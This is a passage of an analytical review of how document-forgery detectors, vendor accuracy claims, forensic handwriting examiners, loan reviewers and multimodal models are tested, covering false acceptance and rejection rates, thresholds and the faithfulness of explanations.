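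According to Microblink, the organisers confirmed the status of all the test cards with government equipment that examines a document under several kinds of light. The competing systems had only phone pictures. FIDO Alliance points out that a card can carry security features that don't appear in visible light. Even better software couldn't detect these in an ordinary photograph, whereas an officer holding the card could see some of them with an ultraviolet lamp. Part of each system's error rate may therefore come from the camera.

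### What the vendors made of their results

Incode announced that its system had identified fraudulent documents "at the rates required by the program goals". According to figures in Biometric Update, its false acceptance rate exceeded even the 10% limit. A later post by Incode credits the company with the lowest "document fraud rate (DFRR)", but DFRR stands for document false *rejection* rate, on which Incode did come first. The wording may have been a mistake or a sales tactic, but a customer would naturally take it to mean that fewer fraudulent documents had got past Incode's system than past its competitors', when Microblink's system and system 3 both let through far fewer.

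IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims "leading document authentication performance" in the Rally but gives no figure. If the company entered the document test, its system was one of the five that met neither the false-acceptance goal nor the false-rejection goal, because the two systems that met one of the goals were Incode's and Microblink's.

In its announcement, Microblink reports its document results accurately. It also advertises "100 percent deepfake detection in DHS-powered testing", but doesn't say how many fakes the system was tested on or how many genuine items it rejected. Snappt's accuracy claim also leaves out the number of genuine items rejected. The number of fakes matters because a detector that misses 3% of them has about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row (0.97 to the power of 100), so a perfect score on 100 fakes can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 3%.

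Anonymity makes such claims hard to check. Only vendors with good results reveal their numbers, so public knowledge of the Rally is skewed towards those results. A bank may be using the product that took part as system 4. It could ask its vendor, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### The earlier round

DHS had already tested document checkers in the Rally's predecessor, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, 12 systems judged 1,000 real state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes, photographed with several kinds of smartphone. The issuing state and the phone used both affected the results. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since included that advice in its digital identity guidelines.

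DHS has not published the detailed error rates. Arun Vemury, who directs its biometric and identity technology centre, said in Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) that they "were quite large", so large that DHS withheld them to avoid helping criminals. This argument has some merit, because forgers could use a table showing that most systems accept fake licences from a certain state to choose which licence to copy. But they would learn very little from an overall rate for "system 7", and DHS released figures of just that kind after the Rally. The banks and agencies that relied on these products had to keep relying on them without the detailed rates. Outsiders also cannot tell whether document checking improved between the two rounds.

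There is some indirect evidence, because DHS also tested face matching and liveness detection (checking that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a mask or a screen). It then worked out how each combination of the three steps would perform. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median of 3,024 combinations accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services and so gains from bad news about untested products, but it attributes these figures to DHS. Vemury similarly told Nextgov that only 5% of the combinations let legitimate people complete the process at least 90% of the time.

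A combination can perform badly even when each of its parts is decent. If three steps each accept 90% of honest people, and their failures are unrelated, only 73% get through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That effect alone doesn't bring the figure down to 46%. Biometric Update reports that 56% of the face-matching systems matched people to their cards more than 99% of the time. The median liveness checker of the slower type, which typically asks the user for a video, accepted 85% of real users, and the median checker of the quicker type made no errors. A good face matcher and a median checker of the slower type would therefore together accept about 84% of real users. Much of the remaining loss probably happened at the document check. This inference is rough, because multiplying typical figures doesn't give the typical result of 3,024 combinations, but it agrees with what Vemury said about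 the error rates.

In tests outside the DHS laboratory, honest people also often fail. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), volunteers photographed their identity cards and themselves with their own phones, and researchers submitted the pictures to five commercial products. The volunteers didn't learn whether the software had accepted them, so they had less reason to keep retaking a picture until it passed. According to SAIC's summary, the median product accepted 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups. Each product combined a document check with a face match, so neither the 15% who weren't accepted nor the differences between groups can be attributed to the document check alone. The vendors also had to delete all the data within 24 hours. This protects the volunteers, but a vendor who learned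 a week later that a card had been wrongly rejected would no longer have the picture needed to find out why.

### Public models and unfamiliar cards

A company can check an identity card without a specialised product by uploading a picture of it to a general multimodal model and asking whether the card is genuine. Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards without training them on that set of cards, which is known as zero-shot testing. Under settings chosen for security, even the strongest models had false acceptance rates above 25%.

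The settings matter because moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, as it did with the lender's software. Imagine a detector that performs as follows:

| Threshold | Forged cards passed | Genuine cards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 75% |

One seller of a weak detector could leave the threshold at 0.50, where the developer had put it, and truthfully advertise that the product wrongly flags only 4% of honest customers. Another could lower the threshold on the same detector to 0.05 and truthfully advertise that it catches 99% of forgeries. The weakness appears only when a tester holds one error rate at an acceptable level and reports the other. A person who asks a chatbot for a one-word answer is worse off than either seller's customers, because the model may lean towards "genuine" or "forged" and, without a score, the user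 can't tell which or correct for it.

The cards in this test were synthetic, so the result may not carry over exactly to forged plastic cards photographed at home. Researchers have good reason to use synthetic cards, because real identity cards contain personal data and real forgeries raise the legal problem that FIDO Alliance ran into. Das and colleagues audited the public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found a persistent "Reality Gap" between the conditions in them and those in which people use detectors. They also describe the neural networks of 2015 to 2020 as doing well in controlled settings but poorly on new datasets and new kinds of attack.

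A network can learn to recognise features of the dataset instead of signs of forgery. Suppose a laboratory scans all its genuine cards on one machine and saves all its fakes from an image editor. A network can then reach a nearly perfect score by recognising the scanner. It will later reject a customer's genuine card because the picture was taken with a phone, and nobody will find out until someone tests the network on cards from elsewhere. Comparing published scores won't expose the problem, because researchers often test on their own data. Das and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of the field for repeating results from the papers it covered without running the detectors under one common procedure.

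Competitions test all entrants on the same data. Biometric Update reported that a 2025 contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics showed that fake identity cards held up to a camera remain difficult to detect. Incode, whose system passed 13.79% of forgeries in the Rally, won the part of the contest that tested protection against a broad range of fakes. The two results are compatible because the tests were different and first place only means that the other entrants did worse.

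### Receipts, tickets and other pages

A detector's results on identity cards are a poor guide to how it will perform on a loan applicant's bank statement. FIDO Alliance sorts identity documents into tiers by their security features and excludes the two lowest tiers from certification. In its view, these documents have too few features for software to detect fraud effectively from a phone picture. They may lack a machine-readable zone or barcode to compare with the printed details, and their layout and fonts may vary between copies. Bank statements and payslips aren't identity documents, but they usually have the same shortcomings. Since an industry body made up largely of sellers and buyers of these checks excludes such identity documents, accuracy claims for payslips deserve at least as much suspicion as claims for those documents.

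The best-controlled evidence on ordinary pages concerns images made by generative models. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, asked whether detectors built for AI-generated photographs also work on AI-generated documents. Earlier tests on the TextFake dataset had found failures on images full of text, but the dataset mixed many kinds of images and generation methods, so nobody could tell whether the documents themselves were the difficulty.

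Fu and colleagues therefore tried to make everything equal except the content. They collected 545 camera pictures of real documents, including books, receipts and tickets, and the same number of ordinary photographs. They then had several generative models redraw every picture at different strengths. At the lowest strength the new image stays close to the original, and at the highest the model regenerates almost all of it. They saved every generated image as a JPEG of the same quality, so that no detector could succeed merely by recognising a file format. Finally, they adjusted each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real images, and counted how many generated ones it caught:

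| Detector | Generated photographs caught | Generated documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% |

The best of the six detectors missed about 41% of the generated documents. The last row is startling, because flagging one image in twenty at random would have caught 5%. Fu and colleagues chose these six because they were known to hold up better than many older detectors, which earlier work had found fall to around 50% accuracy, the level of guesswork, after even light JPEG compression.

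The usual summary statistic, AUC, makes the results look much better. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated image higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gets 50%. DDA has an AUC of 86.8% on documents, but at a tolerable rate of false alarms it misses two in five generated documents. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no lender would use because they would turn away half its customers. On average, the six detectors' AUC was 7.15 percentage points lower on documents than on photographs.

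Setting the threshold on the test images, if anything, made the detectors look better. A buyer who keeps the vendor's threshold cannot be sure that the detector will flag 5% of genuine documents. If the vendor set it using holiday photographs, the detector could flag 1% or 30% of genuine receipts.

The results also depended heavily on which generative model had made the image. DDA caught 95% of the documents redrawn with part of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model widely used to train detectors. It caught only 58% of those almost completely regenerated by a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, and 23% of those the same model had redrawn lightly. B-Free's rates for the same three groups were 91%, 42% and 17%. Testing only on the older model would have overstated how well both detectors work on images from FLUX.1-dev.

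However, a lightly redrawn receipt may still be accurate rather than fraudulent, because the generative model may have reproduced the same shop, date and total. The test therefore measures how well detectors recognise generated images, which addresses only one of the four questions about authenticity. It is still relevant to fraud, because a forger who has a model redraw the total on a receipt leaves the same sort of traces. Fu and colleagues warn that generative editing can also remove the sharp boundaries that detectors of pasted text depend on.

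Documents are harder for detectors than photographs because much of a page is blank, which leaves little to examine. Fu and colleagues cut each image into 25 overlapping squares and had the detectors score every square separately. They compared the highest score with the score of the central square, the only part that many detectors examine. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap averaged 0.24 for photographs and 0.33 for documents. For the detector MIRROR, the gap on documents averaged 0.47, which is enough to change a verdict from "real" to "generated". Two pictures of the same fake receipt could therefore get opposite verdicts if the text were in the middle of one and near the top of the other.

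Detection was better in areas with more text. B-Free caught 43% of generated images when it examined areas without text and 53% when it examined areas with a medium amount. Training the detector to focus on text raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the best previous method. Fu and colleagues also built a larger collection, AIGDoc, with 27,000 generated images from 13 generation methods. Existing detectors still performed poorly on it, and training on documents only partly fixed this.

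The pilot test covered only camera pictures. Fu and colleagues excluded screenshots and files that were digital from the start because these differ from photographs in too many ways. That was right for a controlled experiment, but lenders who receive statements as PDF files can't infer their own error rate from the results. They may get better results than the figures suggest, since a PDF can contain digital signatures, revision history and embedded fonts that a photograph lacks.

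### From the test to the document in hand

The laboratory chooses the share of forgeries in a test, and that share may be very different in actual use. The earlier DHS round used equal numbers of real and fake cards. A system with Incode's error rates would get 92.8% of the verdicts right on such a mixture, and 98.7% right if only 5% of the cards were forged. A program that passed every card without checking it would score 50% in the first case and 95% in the second. A single accuracy figure therefore means almost nothing unless the reader knows the mixture. False acceptance and false rejection rates don't depend on the mixture in this way, so a buyer should insist on having both.

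A detector's error rates depend on the kinds of document in the test. Suppose that a system rejects 3% of genuine driving licences overall, but one licence in ten comes from a state with an unusual design, and the system rejects 21% of those and 1% of the rest. The advertised 3% then greatly understates the risk of rejection for a driver from that state. The FIDO Alliance asks vendors to name the types of document they want tested, such as the driving licences of one country, and counts old and new printings as the same type. A certificate could therefore be based largely on tests of the current design, while a customer holds the previous one, which is still valid.

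Averages hide the same problem in the results for forgeries, where people will exploit it. Suppose that a test contains 50 designs of fake card with 20 copies of each, and that a system catches every copy of 49 designs and none of the fiftieth. Its false acceptance rate is 2%, but for a forger who owns the fiftieth design it is 100%. He can find this out by trying, since he loses little when a card is refused. A bank therefore receives more and more of its forgeries from people who have already seen what gets through, while the set in a laboratory test stays fixed. Trying has also become cheap. Das and colleagues describe an underground service, OnlyFake, that sold realistic fake identity documents for about $15 each.

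The product that customers use may also differ from the one tested. Microblink dates the Rally's tests to between July 2025 and January 2026, so a vendor that has updated its software since then is selling a version that DHS didn't test. SAIC warns that changes after deployment can make a system worse without anyone noticing. The FIDO Alliance tests only the automatic part of a product, even if the vendor's staff normally review doubtful cases, so customers may get better or worse decisions than the certificate implies.

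A lender can estimate the software's false rejection rate himself by running a few hundred statements that the issuing banks have confirmed through it and counting the rejections. The result would apply to his own customers and the files they send. False acceptances are harder to measure because the forgeries the software has passed are filed among the genuine statements, and he will learn about some of them only when the loans go bad.

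## Tests of human examiners on the same questions

A lender who doubts the software's verdict can show the bank statement to an experienced colleague. Unlike most detectors, she can tell him what she thinks is wrong with it. Her reason helps him only if she is right often enough to be worth asking and the fault she names is on the page. Even then, the fault may not be what made her suspicious, because people sometimes decide first and look for a reason afterwards.

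### Why experts need black-box tests

Forensic examiners who compare handwriting, shoe prints or bullets rely mostly on their eyes and experience. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, write that failures in hair comparison, bullet-lead analysis and bite-mark analysis led to a sharply critical review of such fields, commissioned by the US National Academies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed with its own report. When it announced that report, the White House (2016) mentioned wrongful convictions in which forensic science had played a role.

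In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), PCAST asked for black-box studies of methods that depend on significant human judgement. It repeated in an addendum that the only way to establish such a method's reliability is to see how often examiners get the right answer.

It can make sense to treat an examiner as a black box even when she can explain herself, because her reason may be sincere and accurate and still leave the decisive step unchecked. Suppose she attributes a disputed letter to Mr Jones because the letter and his known writing both have a "g" with an open loop. Anyone can look at the pages and confirm the loops. But the attribution also depends on how many other people write their "g" that way, and the examiner usually has only an impression of this from her training and past cases. Long experience doesn't solve the problem, because casework rarely reveals who really wrote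 a letter, and an examiner could make the same mistake for twenty years without finding out.

PCAST also recommended white-box studies, which investigate how examiners reach their conclusions, as a way to improve methods. But it treated black-box tests as the condition for using a subjective method in court.

The National District Attorneys Association, which represents US prosecutors, complained that PCAST had imposed its criteria unilaterally and without citing any literature or authority (NDAA 2016). Courts still need to know how often examiners are wrong, and they can't learn that from an examiner's account of one case, even if it is reasonable to ask why a panel of scientists should set the terms on which courts admit evidence.

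### The handwriting study

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports what was then the largest such test of handwriting examiners. The team came mainly from the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis. The FBI employs handwriting examiners and so had an interest in a good result, but the team published every response, which Khan and Carriquiry say researchers in this field rarely do.

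The 86 participants were practising examiners, half of them with at least 16 years' experience. Over about ten months, each received up to 100 sets of scanned handwriting. Each set contained one questioned sample, usually about half a page long, and between one and five samples from a known writer. The same person had written everything in 44 of the 100 sets, but the examiners didn't know the proportion. To make the other 56 difficult, the team used matching software and lay judges to find different writers with similar handwriting, and its own examiners then removed the easy pairs. Ten of those 56 sets came from twins.

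For each set the examiners chose one of five conclusions:

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The 3.1% is 114 wrong attributions in 3,713 comparisons of different writers. An examiner was therefore about 17 times as likely to conclude "written" when the known writer had written the sample as when somebody else had. For "probably written", the ratio was about seven. "Not written" was about 26 times as common for different writers as for the same writer, and "probably not written" about 23 times, so the results barely support treating the first as proof and the second as a hint.

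These ratios can't be compared directly with those of the card checkers in the Remote Identity Validation Rally. The questions differ, and when Hicklin and colleagues paired samples from different writers, they chose writers with similar handwriting. If most of the writers had been easy to tell apart, the examiners would have made fewer false attributions.

The average also hides large differences between examiners. Forty-four of the 86 made no false attributions, while eight made 61 of the 114. Training mattered more than years of practice. Examiners who had at least two years of formal training and hadn't testified before finishing it gave definite answers 35% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. The better-trained group's "written" answers were right 95.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the others. A lawyer therefore learns less by asking an expert how long she has been doing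 this work than by asking how she was trained.

An examiner's certainty gives some guidance, but it was misleading in many of the most important cases. Participants rated the difficulty of each comparison, and they rated most of those that led to false attributions "easy" or "very easy". One set from a pair of twins produced 23 false attributions, including repeat answers from examiners who saw it twice. Examiners who made this mistake rated the set "easy" 12 times and "very easy" seven times, and none of them rated it difficult.

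### The same pages, a different answer

To measure repeatability, Hicklin and colleagues gave participants ten of their sets a second time, with about 70 other sets in between. The examiners gave the same conclusion 68% of the time and came within one step on the scale 92% of the time. They moved from "written" to "not written", or the reverse, in 1% of cases. Of the 47 people who completed all ten repeats, only one gave the same answer both times for every set.

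Reproducibility, the agreement between different examiners, was lower. Two examiners who saw the same set reached exactly the same conclusion 40.4% of the time. Outright contradictions were again rare, at 1.2%. Examiners mostly disagreed about how strongly to state a conclusion rather than about its direction.

The examiners named the two features of the writing that had influenced them most, but no one tested whether those features had produced their conclusions. The repeated sets provide indirect evidence. The loop on the "g" was the same on both occasions, so if an examiner answered "written" in March and "probably written" in August, the loop may have contributed to both answers but can't fully explain either. Something else changed, perhaps how much weight she gave the loop or what she had seen the day before.

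An independent second opinion would expose most false attributions, provided that the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded. When one examiner wrongly concluded "written", a second examiner who saw the same set gave the same conclusion 7.9% of the time and "probably written" another 11.7%. When the first examiner correctly concluded "written", the second gave one of those two answers 93% of the time.

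The study included no signatures, and as far as Hicklin and colleagues know, none of the writers disguised their handwriting or imitated anybody else's. The results are evidence about how well examiners can tell who wrote an ordinary page, but only weak evidence about whether they would recognise a skilful forgery of the signature on a will. The examiners also worked from scans, couldn't ask for further samples and had no colleague to review their conclusions, which may have made them less accurate than they are in their laboratories.

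In *United States v. Johnsted*, a judge excluded a handwriting expert because the evidence on hand printing, as opposed to cursive writing, was inconclusive. Hicklin and colleagues later found no association between writing style and error rate.

### The dispute over 3.1%

The psychologist Kukucka (2022) argued in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that 3.1% is far too low. He objected partly to how Hicklin and colleagues counted the 547 comparisons of different writers in which the examiner reached no conclusion. They describe these answers as neither right nor wrong but include them in the total when calculating the error rate. Excluding them leaves 114 errors in 3,166 comparisons, which raises the rate to 3.6%.

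That is a small change, but the choice of method can greatly affect an individual examiner's error rate. An examiner who answered "no conclusion" 99 times and made one false attribution would have an error rate of 1% if the "no conclusion" answers were counted and 100% if they were excluded. The example is hypothetical, but one participant did answer "no conclusion" 71% of the time.

The larger disagreement is over whether a wrong "probably written" counts as an error. Hicklin and colleagues use the word "error" only for definite answers. Kukucka counts wrong "probable" answers too, because he believes they influence jurors as much as definite ones, and gets an error rate of 8.2%. He also calculates a rate of 9.1% for the examiners who completed every assigned set, because others had declined to compare some of theirs.

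In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) deny that Kukucka's references support the claim about jurors. They say that participants couldn't choose which comparisons to complete, and that the sets came in an order designed to keep even a half-finished test representative. This is a good answer to the suspicion that examiners skipped the hard comparisons. They also say that the correct figure by Kukucka's method is 9.3%, not 8.2%, and that they had already reported it in an appendix. Kukucka apparently miscounted in the examiners' favour, adding 147 "probably written" answers when 4.8% of 3,713 is about 178.

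Both sides therefore accept a calculation that gives 3.1% and another that gives 9.3%. Which figure is useful depends on how the examiner's answer is used. The lower figure is closer to the risk for an innocent person if a prosecutor proceeds only on a definite attribution, while the higher one is closer if an insurer refuses a claim because its expert thinks the claimant "probably" wrote a letter. Hicklin and colleagues are right that a single number obscures this difference, but most readers will remember the 3.1%, which understates the risk for someone accused on the basis of a "probably".

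Khan and Carriquiry's re-analysis of a black-box study of palm prints shows how much an error rate can depend on how researchers treat missing and inconclusive answers. Many examiners in the study had left comparisons unanswered or called them inconclusive. The reported error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4% once they adjusted for the missing answers, and over 28% if they also treated inconclusive answers as missing. Khan and Carriquiry don't present these as the true rates, since their models relied on assumptions about why answers were missing. But when one examiner found a pair of prints inconclusive, another reached a decision on the same pair 61% of the time, so an inconclusive answer often depended as much on the examiner as on the prints.

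Kukucka also doubts that second opinions protect as much as Hicklin and colleagues infer from their data, because blind checks of every conclusion are rare in practice. Most participants (88%) worked under rules that required review or verification, but a reviewer who already knows the first examiner's answer isn't giving an independent one.

### Loan reviewers and edited statements

The handwriting study couldn't show whether a stated reason was true, because nobody knew in advance which loop or slant should have identified the writer. Edited documents allow a better test, because researchers who keep the originals can check whether an edit caused each fault a reviewer reports.

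Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested human examiners on bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and other financial records. They started with 47 genuine PDF files belonging to one person. AI agents replaced his name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, leaving the amounts, dates, balances and page designs unchanged. This produced 134 forged files in three packages. The editing introduced some mistakes, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement, which Ren and colleagues knowingly left in.

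They hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, gave each of them one package and asked for an ordinary review, including any concerns about authenticity. They didn't reveal that anyone had altered the files. The reviewers returned 132 judgements:

| Judgement | Number | Included a concern that matched an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 115 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 15 | 12 |
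| Insufficient information | 2 | 2 |

Only 14 judgements, or 10.6%, contained a concern that matched a real edit. All 14 were about identifying numbers. In nine, the reviewers reported account numbers that disagreed within one file; in three, taxpayer numbers that differed between forms; and in two, a letter's account number that didn't match the accompanying brokerage statement. The reviewers found a matching concern in nine of the 23 files with an internal contradiction, but in only five of the 78 where they had to compare one file with another. They found none in the 31 files without a known contradiction.

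The reviewers also complained about the appearance of the pages, and none of those complaints matched an edit. In seven judgements on savings statements, they reported transactions that looked cropped or edited, or backgrounds that looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands and layout. The three "Suspicious" judgements that matched no edit were about a large transfer, an account with a zero balance, and tax amounts that seemed to lack their first digits. All of these were in the originals. The transfer came from a maturing deposit, the account was empty, and the tax amounts were below one dollar.

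The seven savings statements are the most instructive, because each judgement combined a true reason with a false one. The reviewer correctly reported that the account numbers disagreed, but wrongly reported ordinary shading as a sign of editing. Perhaps the numbers raised suspicion and made the shading look sinister, or perhaps the shading prompted a closer look at the numbers. The written notes don't show which happened, and the reviewer may not have known either. If the officer in the first section had received only the complaint about the shading, he would have had a correct verdict and a confident reason, but no valid evidence.

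The false reasons may also indicate how these reviewers would treat honest applicants. In 11 of the 17 judgements other than "Clear" (counting a brokerage statement with an unusual income figure), the reviewer questioned something that was already in the genuine document, and so might well have questioned the original. However, the packages contained no genuine files, so the study can't provide a false rejection rate.

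The study can't provide a reliable detection rate for the profession. Three people took part, each with a different package, so nobody can separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the files. They earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows about four minutes per file at most. One of them later reported having mislabelled the results and changed 18 judgements from "Suspicious" to "Clear". That is more than the 14 judgements that matched an edit, so one person's record-keeping can matter a lot in such a small study. Only the first author decided which concerns matched an edit. The study comes from Scam.ai, a company that develops document-fraud detection and gains if lenders lose faith in human review.

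The comparison with the originals is stronger evidence than the 10.6% figure because it doesn't depend on the number of reviewers. A shaded band that also appears in the genuine statement can't be a trace of the forgery. The successful concerns all came from comparing entries that should agree, which a rule check could also do.

### Receipts judged by eye

In tests with receipts of known origin, people do much worse at spotting fakes than some practitioners' confidence would suggest. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, quotes one practitioner as having "yet to see" an AI-generated receipt "that would genuinely fool me". But practitioners can remember only the fakes they noticed, so they can't tell from experience how many they missed.

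*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) introduces SLED-1400, a collection built from 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators produced versions of each photograph from a written description. The researchers showed 136 people without forensic training 20 pictures each, half of them authentic, and told them that some might be AI-generated.

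When people gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8% of the time. They did worst with authentic receipts and lists, calling 51.3% of them synthetic. They called 70.9% of the synthetic ones synthetic, so that verdict was only about 1.4 times as likely for a synthetic receipt or list as for an authentic one. This makes it very weak evidence that a receipt or list is synthetic.

The participants' reasons help explain the mistake. People who wrongly rejected a real receipt wrote that its creases and blurred parts didn't join up naturally, that the paper was warped or that the text was badly aligned. A genuine receipt can have all of these flaws after a week in a pocket. As with the shaded bands on the savings statements, people noticed a real feature but misjudged what it showed. Telling them to look more carefully would probably not help. The slowest fifth of answers were right 60.6% of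 the time and the fastest fifth 72.0%, most likely because people spend longer on pictures they can't decide about.

Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four multimodal models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None of the models labeled an authentic photograph synthetic, but they missed most of the fakes from the best generators. They detected an average of 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while people detected 48.5%, about the same as guessing.

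The models were better at telling the pictures apart than these figures suggest. Gemini 3 Flash has an AUC of 81% when its answers and stated confidence are scored together, compared with 69% for people, but its implicit threshold for answering "synthetic" was very high. The authentic photographs came from public collections and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data, which could have made them easier for the models to accept as authentic.

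Asking several models is a poor way to get a second opinion. All four models missed the same 38.8% of synthetic pictures, whereas Tan and colleagues calculate that independent models with the same average success would all have missed about 9.9%. Most of this gap arises because all four models do badly on pictures from some generators. If the models' errors were independent within the output of each generator, they would still all miss about 29% of the pictures. A forger can choose a generator that all four models do badly on, and a lender who consults them would then receive four verdicts of "real" that are little more informative than one.

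People's errors correlated much less with any one model's errors (0.26 to 0.34) than the models' errors did with each other (0.66 to 0.84). Some of that difference may be noise, because on average fewer than three people judged each picture in this comparison. The pattern still suggests that a person can sometimes catch what the models miss. One participant rejected a synthetic picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, whereas all four models confidently accepted it. But a disagreement between a person and a model doesn't show which of them is right, and both people and models were wrong on 15.2% of pictures.

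People did much better in *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Thirty annotators rated the appearance of 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a score of 3 or below as a verdict of "AI-generated". With that cutoff, people caught 77.0% of the generated receipts and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the real ones, far below the 51.3% in SLED-1400.

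The two tests differ in ways that could easily produce the gap. The annotators rated how realistic a receipt looked and never had to declare it fake, and all the generated receipts came from one company's models. The results also depend on the threshold, as they do for software. If the researchers had counted scores of 4 as "AI-generated" too, the annotators would have caught 93.1% of the generated receipts and wrongly flagged 30.7% of the real ones. Neither test can therefore establish a single rate at which people reject genuine receipts.

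Zhang and colleagues also tested five multimodal models, and the results varied widely. A Claude Sonnet model caught 97.2% of the generated receipts and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the real ones. Grok 4 caught almost all the generated receipts but flagged 90.3% of the real ones. The models tested on SLED-1400 rejected nothing authentic, but these results show that this isn't true of multimodal models in general.

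Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' lead over people to arithmetic. Image generators draw numbers without computing them, so a receipt may list items that add up to $24.74 but show a subtotal of $24.99. Someone who looks only at the typeface and layout won't notice the error. But the annotators were told to judge only appearance and typically spent 14 seconds on each receipt, so the comparison doesn't measure how well an accountant would do by adding up the figures.

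The arithmetic may also explain less of the models' success than Zhang and colleagues suggest. When they discounted every detection that rested on arithmetic alone, the Claude model's F-score fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. The model had also reported implausible addresses and other faults, any of which might have been enough for a detection.

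## Tests of the explanations that systems give

An explanation can add evidence to a verdict by pointing to something in the document that a person can check, or by helping him judge whether the verdict is wrong. Suppose a lender's software attaches the sentence "The total is in a different font" to 60% of its correct "forged" verdicts and to 60% of its mistaken ones. An officer who only reads the sentence learns nothing beyond the verdict, because the likelihood ratio for the sentence is 1. The sentence becomes useful if he opens the file and looks at the fonts, provided that mismatched totals are more common in forgeries than in genuine documents.

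An explanation may say something true about a document without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't give the software's actual reason for the verdict. Even a faithful explanation can be worthless, for example if the software reacted to the font of a total but the employer prints every total in that font. A test of explanations may therefore measure truth, faithfulness or neither.

### Heat maps and feature attributions

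A feature attribution divides a detector's score among the parts of its input, and a heat map displays the result as colours on the page. The simplest method is to cover one patch of the page at a time and record how far the score falls. If a payslip scores 0.80 for tampering, but 0.35 with the total covered and 0.79 with the logo covered, the map colours the total strongly and the logo faintly.

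Covering hundreds of patches is slow, so many programs use gradients instead. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by that number estimates the number's contribution to the score. In the simplified detector described earlier, the last layer received 2.1, 0.6 and 0.7 and multiplied them by 0.9, −1.4 and 0.5, so their contributions to the sum of 1.4 are 1.89, −0.84 and 0.35. These contributions are exact for a single layer of this kind. In a network with many layers they are only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes.

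The mask that a tampering detector returns shows the areas of the page that the detector classifies as altered. An attribution map looks similar but estimates what led to that classification. For example, a detector may mark the total in a table because the total's compression differs from that of the surrounding table. The mask would then show only the total, while a good attribution map would also highlight part of the table.

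A researcher can test an attribution map by deleting the regions it ranks highest and checking whether the score falls further than after an equal deletion elsewhere. In *Not Every Cue Is Evidence*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply this test to pictures of faces. They use gradients to rank the patches of a picture by their importance to a written clue, such as a badly blended jawline. They then blank out the 32 highest-ranked patches in one copy and the 32 lowest-ranked in another, and compare the probability that the model assigns to the clue in each. Blanking out any patches damages a picture, and comparing the two copies removes most of that general effect.

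Deletion tests are harder to interpret on documents. Koltsov and colleagues list redaction blocks among the visible signs of clumsy editing, so a black rectangle over the total could raise a detector's score instead of lowering it. A tester should make the same deletions on genuine pages to find out how much of the change in score comes from the deletion itself.

The model-randomisation test checks whether the map depends on anything the detector has learned. The tester replaces the network's learned settings with random numbers, which destroys its ability to detect forgeries, and computes the map again for the same page. If the new map looks much like the old one, the old map was showing features of the page, such as the dark edges of printed characters, and can't explain the verdict. An officer could easily miss this failure on a document, because most of a page is blank and a map that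 merely highlights ink will often highlight the figures a forger would want to change.

Tests on document fraud have mainly used maps to find the altered text. Koltsov and colleagues' system scored 0.659 out of 1 with the page alone, 0.751 with the tampering detector's heat map added, and 0.794 with the numbered boxes they finally chose. The map therefore contained useful information about where the text was altered. But it showed the detector's probability of tampering at each point, so this result is not evidence of what produced those probabilities.

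### Explanations in words

Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TextShield-R1*, train a multimodal model to return a verdict, a location and a written explanation together. They start with altered and generated photographs, which are easier to obtain than altered documents, and then move on to images of text. For about a quarter of the text images, the model learns from complete annotations, including written reasons. For the rest, it generates its own reasoning and receives rewards for five things:

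- classifying the image as real, altered or wholly generated
- identifying how the forger made the altered part
- locating the altered text
- reading that text correctly
- putting the answer in the required format

None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning is true. If the model cited a misaligned digit that was actually aligned, it could still receive the full reward as long as it got everything else right.

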